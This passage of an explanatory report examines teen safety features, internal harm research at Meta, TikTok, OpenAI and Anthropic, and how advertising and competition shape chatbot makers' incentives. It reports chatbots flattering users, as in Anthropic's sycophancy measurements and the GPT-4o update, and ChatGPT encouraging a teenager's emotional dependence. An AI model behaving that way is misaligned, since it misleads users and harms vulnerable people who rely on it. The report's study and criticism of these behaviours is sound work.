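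The same advantage didn't help with emotional dependence. The testers ran 168 prompts about friendship and growing up in both rounds, and despite OpenAI's promise about dependence, most answers were practically identical. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it answered "You don't have to stop talking to me", in July and again in the new version. Torney, who works on AI at Common Sense Media, said parents wouldn't notice how little had changed (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

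On crisis referrals, OpenAI replied that in its own, larger dataset, more hotline resources appeared for under-18s during the test period. That could be consistent with the institute's finding. If more teenagers raised a crisis in September than in July, perhaps because school had started, ChatGPT could have shown more hotlines in total while naming one in a smaller share of answers. OpenAI would have to publish that share to settle the question. The institute says the company has released no safety data for individual features.

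The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that its test has limits. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the rounds, so the differences may not come from the teenage settings. The institute also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed with each other or test voice conversations. According to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, a severe harm makes a product an "unacceptable risk" even if it is infrequent, and good results elsewhere can't offset it. The label therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT is dangerous for a typical teenager asking a history question.

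The institute takes money from industry as well as philanthropy, and Common Sense Media's funders include OpenAI. The two also campaigned together for a California ballot measure on children and AI, as Common Sense Media (2026) announced in January. This funding would be more worrying if the verdict had been favorable. Bias against OpenAI is more likely, since an organization that campaigns for stricter rules has some interest in finding that voluntary ones fail. But the institute published the main results of its prompts in detail, showed OpenAI a draft and made corrections, and OpenAI has disputed the meaning of the findings more than the transcripts.

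The institute wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until independent tests show that the protections work. OpenAI had argued against such bans in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), comparing them to keeping an earlier generation off the internet until 18. The company said nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. A ban would take that benefit away from students who have never had a troubling conversation with a chatbot.

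### Character.AI's ban

In late November 2025, as it had promised a month earlier, Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat, the part of its product that worried people most. It offered them Stories instead, a format in which users make choices in an interactive tale. A ban like this avoids most of the steps that other safety features depend on, because nobody has to find it in a menu and there is no notification to dismiss.

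The company kept its promise in that it made the change on time. Whether minors have stopped chatting with its characters depends almost entirely on the third step, recognizing who is a minor. Character.AI said it would check ages with its own model and outside tools, but a ban gives teenagers a stronger reason to lie about their age than extra protections do. A 16-year-old in ChatGPT for Teens can still talk to ChatGPT, while on Character.AI she loses a companion she may have talked to every day and might get back by entering a false birth date.

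An outside test of the ban could follow the one for ChatGPT. Testers would register accounts as adults, chat like a 13-year-old for several weeks, and record how many accounts lose access and how soon. The test should run past any waiting period the company declares. Character.AI could also publish how many accounts it has reclassified as belonging to minors since November 2025, and how much those accounts had been used for open-ended chat.

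## What companies do with their own research on harm

Outsiders know how few teenagers turned on Take a Break mainly because lawsuits forced Meta to hand over its figures. Platforms have also studied whether their products make people unhappy, and much of that research became public through lawsuits or leaks.

A company has good reasons to study the harm its product may do. If its researchers find that girls feel worse after looking at retouched selfies, its designers know which feature to change and can check whether the change helped. But the study is a record of what the company knew and when. In a lawsuit, the plaintiffs can usually demand it and argue that the company knew of a danger but neither removed it nor warned anyone.

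Suppose the makers of the cooking chatbot run a study and find that its weight-loss tips lead some users to skip meals. The study makes them look careful if they remove the tips, but it may become the strongest evidence against them in court if they keep the tips because removing them would lower retention. The legal risk therefore lies mostly in findings that a company doesn't act on, which are often expensive to fix, and a company that never ran the study has less evidence to hand over in a lawsuit.

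Companies also take a risk when they publish their research. In 2014, Facebook and Cornell University researchers reported an experiment on the feeds of 689,003 users, in which people who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negative ones. The public reaction was mostly anger that Facebook had run the experiment without asking users.

### The Instagram teen studies

In the 18 months to spring 2021, Facebook's researchers gave five presentations on teenagers' mental health, based on focus groups, diary studies and surveys. Haugen leaked them, and Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021), in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*, reported the main findings in the Wall Street Journal:

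- 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse.
- More than 40% of the American and British teenagers who felt "unattractive" said the feeling had begun on Instagram.
- Of the teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced the wish to kill themselves to Instagram.

A 2019 slide stated a similar result more strongly: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." This overstates the result, because the figure covers only girls who had such issues and reflects what they believed about the cause.

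Facebook gave the two main slide decks to Congress that September and published them with notes. *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* explains that the survey randomly assigned each person one of six questions and then one follow-up topic. As a result, fewer than 150 teenage girls in six countries answered the questions about body image. Facebook adds in its notes on the second deck that the survey covered only Instagram users, so it couldn't compare them with non-users, and that its methods weren't suitable for studying causes.

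The small sample matters less than it seems. With 150 answers from a random sample, the margin of error on 32% is about 7.5 percentage points, so the true share would probably be between a quarter and two-fifths. Even a quarter would worry a company with millions of teenage users. The objection about causes is stronger, because a girl who already dislikes her body may seek out pictures of fitness models, and she may blame Instagram because her friends do.

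Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, objected in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the coverage left out the good news. On every one of 12 issues except body image, girls who struggled with the issue more often said Instagram made it better than worse. These issues included loneliness and anxiety. This is fair context, but comfort for lonely girls doesn't cancel harm to girls with eating disorders, who may be different people.

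Facebook also had better evidence than these slides. In 2021 it surveyed tens of thousands of users and matched their answers with records of how long they spent on Instagram and what they saw there. Publishing that work would have answered its critics more convincingly than notes on small studies.

Before the leak, executives had described the subject quite differently in public. Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that research showed social apps could benefit mental health. In August, two senators asked for the internal studies, and Facebook sent a six-page letter without them, saying it kept such research confidential to encourage frank discussion. That reason has some merit, since researchers will write more cautiously if they expect newspapers to publish their work. But it doesn't explain why executives cited outside studies that found little correlation with depression and left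 out their own. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, visited Facebook in January 2020 to hear about its work on bullying and social pressure. He told Wells and colleagues that nobody suggested the company had research showing a problem.

Some of the leaked evidence favors Facebook. Staff told Zuckerberg in 2020 that hiding like counts had not changed overall measures of well-being, even though it reduced negative comparison. That finding makes his reluctance to launch Project Daisy, the plan to hide the counts, easier to defend. But it also makes the later optional launch look worse, because executives argued for the launch partly by saying that parents and the press would take it as a sign that Instagram cared.

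### What users said had happened to them

Béjar, who later organized the audit of Instagram's safety tools, returned to Meta as a consultant in 2019. In the survey he publicized, Instagram asked people what had happened to them in the past seven days, which they can answer more reliably than why they feel sad. According to an internal Instagram document, the company's existing survey focused on experiences that broke its rules. In the new one, it asked a random sample of users about 22 kinds of bad experience, including those that didn't break its rules, so that staff could track progress every six months.

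Among users under 16, 26% recalled a bad experience in the past week from seeing hostility toward someone over race, religion or identity. More than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after viewing other people's posts, and 13% had received unwanted sexual advances. The company had revised these figures down from its first estimates.

Meta's public statistics made such problems look rare, largely because they measured something else. Meta reported prevalence, the share of all content views that go to posts breaking its rules. Suppose 5 in every 10,000 posts that a teenager sees are hostile and break the rules. If she sees 300 posts a day, she sees 2,100 a week, and the chance that at least one of them is hostile is

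$$1 - (1 - 0.0005)^{2100} \approx 0.65$$

A prevalence of 0.05% can therefore be accurate even when about two-thirds of teenagers see such a post every week, because prevalence doesn't measure how many teenagers are exposed. Meta's definitions also left out messages that upset people without breaking a rule.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, pointed out that the survey covered users worldwide and didn't define an unwanted advance precisely. Some of the 13% may have been reporting a clumsy compliment from a classmate, so the figure is a poor measure of crime. But a company that wants to know how often teenagers receive unwanted messages has to let them decide which ones are unwanted. Béjar sent the results to Zuckerberg and other executives in October 2021, on the day Haugen testified to Congress, and described them to a Senate committee two years later.

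### Project Mercury

The teen studies and Béjar's survey asked people about their experiences. In 2020, Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen instead studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook, in research code-named Project Mercury. People who stayed off it for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to the school districts' filing, as described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

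Meta called off further work on the study. Staff said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. One researcher disagreed, writing that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that staying quiet would resemble tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. Stone says Meta stopped because the method was flawed.

The objection about media coverage is a serious one. People who have read that Facebook makes users miserable may expect to feel better after giving it up, and report that they do. Researchers can't hide the change from participants as they can with a dummy pill. However, they can ask beforehand what people expect and check whether only those who expected to feel better did, so a flawed method would have been a good reason to run a better study.

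A published experiment gives some idea of what a better study might have found. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) and other academics worked with Meta to compare people who deactivated Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election with people who did so for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Facebook effect would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. In an exploratory analysis, Allcott and colleagues found that women under 25 drove the Instagram effect. This fits the leaked teen studies, but the experiment wasn't designed to establish differences between groups.

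Mercury's result was probably right about the direction of the effect, though the average effect may well have been small. Meta could have published it with that caveat. The plaintiffs also allege that Meta later told Congress it had no ability to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Mercury makes that answer hard to accept, because Meta had a method it could have applied to Instagram's teenage users with their parents' consent. It doesn't prove the answer false, since Mercury studied Facebook and the quoted result doesn't single out girls.

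### Compulsive use on TikTok

The Kentucky complaint that revealed how little TikTok's 60-minute prompt achieved also describes the company's research on compulsive use. TikTok's staff linked such use to anxiety, weaker memory and less empathy, and noted that it interfered with sleep, schoolwork and time with family. These are correlations, and a teenager who is already anxious may scroll more.

According to the complaint, TikTok also thought a person had formed a habit after watching 260 videos. At eight seconds a video, that takes under 35 minutes. Kentucky treats the habit as an addiction, but the figure doesn't establish that. The figure looks more like a growth team's estimate of when a new user starts coming back regularly. If so, TikTok may have had commercial reasons to know it, whether or not the company worried about harm.

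### Meta after the leak

Facebook responded to Haugen's leak in October 2021 by closing some internal discussion groups on safety to employees who didn't work on it. In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to see which posts were spreading, and offered a replacement that fewer of them could access. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* says that Meta has done far less self-critical research since Haugen's disclosures, though it gives no count.

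In September 2025, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a Senate committee that after the leak the company's lawyers had discouraged or altered research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta rejected this and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. Meta could have approved that many studies while its lawyers kept certain questions out of them.

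Meta also has a program that gives outside research institutions data from the Instagram accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds if the teenager and a parent consent, according to its guide for participants. Researchers can then compare what teenagers report with what they actually did. The families that agree may be unusually careful, but the program partly addresses the old complaint that only Meta could see the data.

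Still, most of what the public knows about Meta's internal findings came out against the company's wishes. *Mountains of Evidence*, published by After Babel, announces a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies, all from whistleblowers or litigation. The catalogue's compilers include Haidt, who argues with Zachary Rausch in *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) that the damage is large enough to affect whole populations. Leaks and court exhibits are likely to contain more bad news than Meta's research in an average year.

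### The OpenAI and MIT studies

OpenAI has voluntarily published more of this kind of research. In March 2025, the company and the MIT Media Lab released two studies of ChatGPT and emotional well-being, both limited to adults.

For the first, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used software to check more than 3 million conversations for cues such as loneliness, dependence and pet names, without anyone reading them. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared a random group of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day.

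In November 2024 they also surveyed both groups and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from power users. The two groups gave similar answers. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to. The groups differed more in their conversations, where power users showed every kind of emotional cue more often. Still, most power users rarely showed any. Roughly the top tenth showed them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

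An average across all users would hide these people. The survey may also have missed some of them, because it appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones, and because replying was optional.

In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice, making nine conditions. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

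| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Contact with people | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | Lower | No clear difference | Lower | Lower |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Yes | Lower | No clear difference | Lower | Lower |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | Yes | Higher | No clear difference | Lower | Lower |
| More time per day | No | Higher | Lower | Higher | Higher |

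The first three rows compare people at the same level of daily use. The differences were small, a few hundredths of a point on the four-point loneliness scale. The advantages of voice faded with longer use. People who talked to the neutral voice for longer had less contact with others and more problematic use than people who typed for as long. Among heavy users, those who discussed non-personal topics were more dependent than those who could choose their topics, so keeping a chatbot to practical matters doesn't clearly protect people.

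The finding in the last row made the headlines, but it is also the weakest evidence of cause. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned participants to type or talk, but participants chose how long they used ChatGPT. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the longest was nearly 28. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start. But if a man's wife moved out in the second week, he would be lonelier by the fourth and might also have talked to ChatGPT more. The starting questionnaire couldn't record that, so the analysis would link his loneliness to ChatGPT.

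The random assignment does provide some evidence about the effect of time spent with the chatbot. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes for people assigned text, and the assignment caused that difference. If an extra minute or two did much harm, the engaging-voice group should have ended the month worse off, and on average it didn't. But the voice might have had benefits that hid the harm, and a two-minute difference is very weak evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot all evening.

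On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month but had slightly less contact with other people. The trial doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because everyone in it used the chatbot and a holiday could have had the same effects. More than 60% of recruits didn't finish, and they may have differed from those who did. Phang told Platformer that other studies would have to repeat the findings before anyone could consider them definitive.

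The trial tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since removed from ChatGPT, so a repeat would have to use a newer model for its results to apply to what people use there now. The repeat should also assign some people to five minutes of use a day, some to thirty and some to none, to test directly whether use causes harm.

In *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with MIT, OpenAI published findings that were unwelcome for a company that wants people to come back daily. It listed most of the study's limitations itself and released the software for detecting emotional cues for others to use. However, the research had little immediate effect on OpenAI's product. The sycophantic GPT-4o update came out a month later.

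### How many users are in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer applied these rates to more than 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together.

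Rare conditions are hard to count. Suppose 500 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them finds 400 and misses 100. If it also wrongly flags 3 in every 10,000 of the other users, that adds about 300 people. The company would then report about 700 people, or 0.07%, when the true figure is 500, or 0.05%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change considerably, but the post doesn't give the detector's error rates.

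The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. In any group of 800 million people, many will be in crisis, and some will tell a chatbot about it. To learn whether the product contributes, OpenAI would need to compare versions of it, or at least publish the same measure regularly so that outsiders could see whether the share jumps after an update. OpenAI is candid that later figures may not be comparable with these, but that makes such tracking harder.

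OpenAI published the figures in the same post that claimed a large fall in bad responses, so readers learned about the problem and the progress together. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and they are probably more alarming than anything OpenAI was required to disclose. Facebook gave the senators no comparable figures in 2021.

OpenAI said it would run its emotional reliance tests on future models before release. But even experts disagree about what a good answer is, and clinicians who judged similar answers agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

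### Anthropic's studies of Claude

In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic measured how often its model told people what they wanted to hear. It used an automatic classifier to check whether Claude pushed back, kept its position under challenge, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of guidance conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships (quoted in Willison, 2026).

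The figure for relationships worries me more. If someone describes a quarrel with her sister, Claude gets only one side, and agreeing too readily could make the quarrel worse. In conversations about spirituality, a classifier that looks for pushback may mislabel ordinary respect as flattery, because a chatbot has no obvious reason to argue with a person who finds comfort in prayer. The percentage doesn't separate these conversations from ones where a person believes he is a prophet and the chatbot has good reason to argue.

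ThePrint reports that Anthropic also rated 94% of legal questions and 81% of health questions as high-stakes or extremely high-stakes, while Claude acknowledged its limitations in only 47% of conversations.

Another Anthropic study covered 1.5 million conversations and found rare cases in which Claude undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, the people affected at first rated those conversations positively. This is direct evidence from a chatbot maker that users can rate harmful answers highly. Neither study followed users to see how their decisions turned out.

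### Researchers who left

Some researchers behind this kind of work have since left OpenAI. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress, left around the end of 2025 and joined Anthropic. Her move to a rival isn't evidence of pressure, but Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in 2025, did complain of pressure. He wrote to colleagues that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. His subject was AI's economic effects, but a company that dislikes unfavorable findings about jobs may also dislike them about loneliness.

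Mrinank Sharma, lead author of the study of 1.5 million conversations, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026. In a public letter, he described constant pressures, within himself and the organization, to set aside what mattered most. He didn't accuse Anthropic of suppressing his findings, which the company had published.

### Openness at the same age

OpenAI and Anthropic have been more open than the platforms were at the same age. ChatGPT was a little over two years old when OpenAI published the MIT trial. Instagram was about nine when its researchers began studying teenagers' mental health in depth, and nearly eleven when the public learned of the research. Facebook was almost fourteen when Ginsberg and Burke discussed the evidence on passive use.

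Judging chatbot makers by their age is generous, though, because they could learn from the platforms' history and reached a comparable audience much faster. They have also chosen what to disclose. Outsiders learned the most about Meta from experiments in which it compared two versions of a product and from the decisions that followed, and no chatbot maker has voluntarily published a comparable set. Outsiders don't know whether any of these companies has an internal study like Meta's Project Mercury.

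Lawsuits will make it more expensive for chatbot makers to be open about their research on harm, as they did for Meta. One safeguard against withholding findings is to commit to publishing them before anyone knows what they are. The MIT trial partly did this, since the researchers registered their questions in advance and an outside university also held the findings. The research foundation that a settlement now requires of Meta may offer similar protection if Meta can't control what the foundation studies.

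The most useful study would also be fairly cheap. When OpenAI or Anthropic tests two versions of a chatbot, it could ask a random sample of adults in each group, with their consent, how lonely they have felt over the past month. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one from deactivating Facebook, it would need answers from about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.06^2} \approx 4{,}400$$

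people in each group. With an audience as large as ChatGPT's, finding 8,800 willing users shouldn't be hard. The company would have to keep both versions running for a month and publish the answer even if the lonelier group came back more often.

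## Revenue and rivals as sources of growth pressure

If a company finds that its lonelier users come back more often, the value of those visits depends on how the company earns money. Chatbot makers earn it from advertising, flat monthly subscriptions and charges for each use. An extra hour of chatting can be profitable under one arrangement and lose money under another.

### What one extra hour is worth

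Suppose a user of the cooking chatbot stays an hour longer one evening and gets 30 more answers. The prices in this example are invented. Each answer costs the company 0.3 cents in computing, so the hour costs 9 cents. If the company sells ads, it shows one after every fifth answer and earns 3 cents per ad. If it sells subscriptions, the user pays $20 a month however long they chat. If it charges per use, the user pays 1 cent per answer.

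| Source of revenue | Income from the hour | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 18 cents | 9 cents | Gain of 9 cents |
| Flat subscription | Nothing | 9 cents | Loss of 9 cents |
| Payment per use | 30 cents | 9 cents | Gain of 21 cents |

Under a subscription, the extra hour pays off only if it makes the user more likely to renew. If $F$ is the monthly fee, $c$ the computing cost and $\Delta q$ the rise in the chance of renewal, the company gains when

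$$F \, \Delta q > c$$

For a subscription company, a rise of 0.45 percentage points in the chance of renewal covers the 9 cents that an extra hour of chat costs. A short visit on another day probably raises that chance more than a third hour in one evening. Someone who chats for eight hours a day costs the company $21.60 a month, which is more than they pay. So the company wants frequent visits but gains little from very long ones. OpenAI's choice of measures in August 2025 fits this. It rejected time spent, which costs it money, and kept return visits, which help to predict renewals.

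A company's source of revenue also affects how much credit it deserves for break reminders. A costly signal is an act a company probably wouldn't take if its pledge were only for show, because the company loses something by taking it. A reminder that sends a subscriber to bed an hour early isn't a costly signal, because it saves the company 9 cents. Once the company sells ads, the same reminder becomes a costly signal because it loses the company 9 cents.

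In the short run, free users who see no ads cost a company money without bringing any in. Companies accept this because some of these users will subscribe later, and because investors watch the number of users.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI earns money from consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, usage-based access for developers, and advertising, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

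OpenAI turned to advertising last. In May 2024, Altman called ads "a last resort" and described combining them with AI as "uniquely unsettling", according to the marketing blog Digital Applied (2026). On February 9, 2026, OpenAI started showing ads to American users on its free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. It has promised always to offer a plan without ads but left open the possibility of showing ads on other paid plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*.

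OpenAI's ad business has grown quickly from a small base. In March, its annualized revenue was $100 million, and fewer than 20% of free and Go users saw an ad on a given day, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026). The annualized figure reached $1 billion at the end of August. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers were using the system and ads had reached 83 countries, The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put annualized ad revenue at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales (EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026)), though the $3 billion figure may reflect only a few days of heavy shopping. Ads still make up only about 4–6% of OpenAI's annualized revenue of roughly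 $50 billion.

OpenAI has told investors to expect far more. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), its April forecast was $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, $11 billion in 2027 and $100 billion by 2030, when it expects to have 2.75 billion weekly users. It will almost certainly miss the 2026 forecast, because ad sales for the year come to less than $1.5 billion if they rose steadily between the published figures.

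The 2030 forecast works out to about $36 a year per weekly user. OpenAI was earning about $2 a year per weekly user at its pre-holiday rate, when it had a little over a billion weekly users. New users alone can't close that gap, so each user would have to bring in about 18 times as much.

OpenAI could achieve much of this growth without keeping anyone online longer, by showing ads to more of its users and charging more for each ad. Most campaigns in ChatGPT already pay for clicks or for results such as sales, so two minutes of questions about washing machines can earn OpenAI more than an evening of talk about a divorce. Doolpa reports that OpenAI also shows no ads to under-18s or near conversations about health, mental health or politics. The pressure therefore differs from that on Facebook or TikTok, where each extra minute of scrolling makes room for more ads whatever the user is looking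 at.

OpenAI has also made promises about its ads. It labels them and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and it says that they don't influence those answers and that advertisers can't see private conversations. But the system uses the current conversation to choose an ad and may also use other ChatGPT activity, depending on the country and the user's settings. OpenAI's advertising principles of January 2026 included a commitment not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. In August, the company wrote that its measures of trust and user experience had "remained strong", but it didn't give the figures. It also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with people in ChatGPT, and users will have more trouble recognizing ads that resemble the conversation around them.

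### Anthropic and the others

Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. It argued in *Claude is a space to think* that the most useful exchange with an AI may be a short one. It conceded that some advertising, such as sponsored content users choose to see, might avoid its concerns, but wrote that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company builds them into its revenue targets. OpenAI's forecasts somewhat support this worry, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in raising it.

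Outsiders can easily check whether Anthropic keeps its pledge to keep Claude free of ads, but the pledge probably costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI. Businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June 2026, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), and advertising to consumers would add little. Being free of ads also helps with marketing. Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial in which a chatbot interrupts fitness advice to sell height-increasing insoles. It ended with the words "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude" (PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*). EMARKETER's *Anthropic bets on trust over ads in AI chat* notes that the company left itself room to reconsider.

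Even without ads, Anthropic is under pressure to raise usage because many of its business customers pay by volume. Some were shocked by how much their own programmers had spent, and Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes corporations complaining that their bills had gone from nothing to $10 million. Business customers resist wasteful use in a way that consumers often don't, because a finance department that gets such a bill will ask whether the work was worth it, while a lonely person with a free account gets no bill and may never ask whether the time was well spent.

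Anthropic's legal form and voting structure may also reduce the pressure from investors. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. These arrangements allow Anthropic to turn down revenue for users' sake, but they don't require it to. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation.

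The other chatbot makers combine these sources of revenue differently:

- Google sells subscriptions that include Gemini and shows ads beside AI-written answers in its search engine. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there were no plans for ads in the Gemini app.
- Meta gives its assistant away. Since December 2025 it has used people's chats with it, in most countries, to choose the ads and posts they see on Facebook and Instagram. A long chat can therefore earn money later, even though the chat contains no ads.
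- Character.AI sells a subscription for about $10 a month and shows ads to people who don't pay. Its users come for long conversations with invented characters, so its ad income probably depends more on time spent than ChatGPT's does.

### Why a firm may not limit use alone

Even a company that wants its users to spend less time online may worry that they will spend the saved time with a rival. Suppose two apps, A and B, have the same teenage users. Each would earn $115 million a year, but lawsuits and public anger about heavy use cost each $15 million. This cost falls on the whole industry and disappears only if both firms set a daily time limit.

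Suppose a limit on teenagers' use costs a firm $10 million in revenue if its rival has a limit too. If the rival has none, the firm loses $25 million, because teenagers move much of their time to the rival, which gains $15 million.

| | B sets a limit | B sets no limit |
|---|---|---|
| **A sets a limit** | A earns $105m, B earns $105m. Teenagers spend 3 hours a day on the two apps | A earns $75m, B earns $115m. Teenagers spend 3 hours 50 minutes |
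| **A sets no limit** | A earns $115m, B earns $75m. Teenagers spend 3 hours 50 minutes | A earns $100m, B earns $100m. Teenagers spend 4 hours |

Both firms earn more if both set limits than if neither does. But each earns more without a limit whatever the other does, so neither sets one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If only A sets a limit, it gives up a quarter of its earnings and its users save only ten minutes a day.

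An outside authority could change this by fining any firm that doesn't set a limit. If the fine were more than $25 million a year, each firm would do better to set a limit, whatever its rival did.

The argument is that a firm that limits use on its own loses money while its users gain almost nothing. The first claim is true whenever use brings in revenue, but the second depends on how many people switch to rivals. If teenagers spent most of the saved time asleep, a limit at one company would help them a good deal, and the company couldn't use its rivals as an excuse.

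### Do restricted teenagers switch?

Meta has adopted this argument. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), it wrote that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another" and called on YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same limits. It has a commercial reason to want this, since the settlement it was announcing binds only Meta, though some of the payments depend on what YouTube and TikTok do.

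Research reported in November 2026 partly supports Meta. Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and two colleagues applied the settlement's rules to records of teenagers' app use from a large American study of child development. Meta accounted for only 19.7% of the teenagers' time on five major platforms (Spangler, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*, Newsday).

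| Rule | Meta's apps only | All five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who would reach the two-hour daily cap | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Use prevented by the cap on heavy-use days | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Users affected by a block from midnight to 6 a.m. | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Use prevented by the block on late nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

The two-hour cap would affect about eight times as many teenagers if it covered every platform. However, the larger figure, 63.1%, seems to be based on a single two-hour limit across all five platforms. If each company had its own two-hour cap, a girl who spent an hour and a half on Instagram and another hour and a half on TikTok wouldn't reach either. Matching limits at each company would therefore affect fewer teenagers than that, unless the companies counted time together or set shorter limits.

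The researchers measured how much use the rules would cover, but nobody in the data was under a limit. With one in place, teenagers might spend all 58 minutes on TikTok instead, or use them all to sleep. Hale calls the results an "outer limit" on how many teenagers the settlement may affect.

An older experiment gives better evidence on switching, though only for adults. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, which freed about an hour a day for the average person. People spent less time online overall and more on offline activities, such as watching television alone and seeing friends and family. Teenagers who are shut out of one app at nine in the evening and have TikTok on the same phone may well switch more than those adults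 did. But Meta's "simply move" is probably too strong, and a limit at one company should do some good.

AI companies use the same reasoning about risks that have little to do with well-being. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share-listing documents describe slowing down AI development as something the whole industry would have to do together. About a month later, Anthropic delayed training its next model until at least January 2027 without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which suggests that a company may have some room to act alone even when it says it can't.

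### OpenAI's "Code Orange"

A chatbot maker can see itself as competing with more than other companies' products. A leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that would compete even with human interaction "in the broader game" (The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*).

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff, writing that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He complained about the safer GPT-5 and linked to the memo that set the goal of increasing daily active users by 5%. Staff had less than three months to meet that goal, but the damage from a clingier chatbot might take longer to appear in the data.

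The same month, Altman announced the friendlier tone and said ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to verified adults. This reversed OpenAI's earlier position. In 2020, it supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends, and many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's staff argued over whether to allow such uses, and the two companies eventually parted. In 2021, OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

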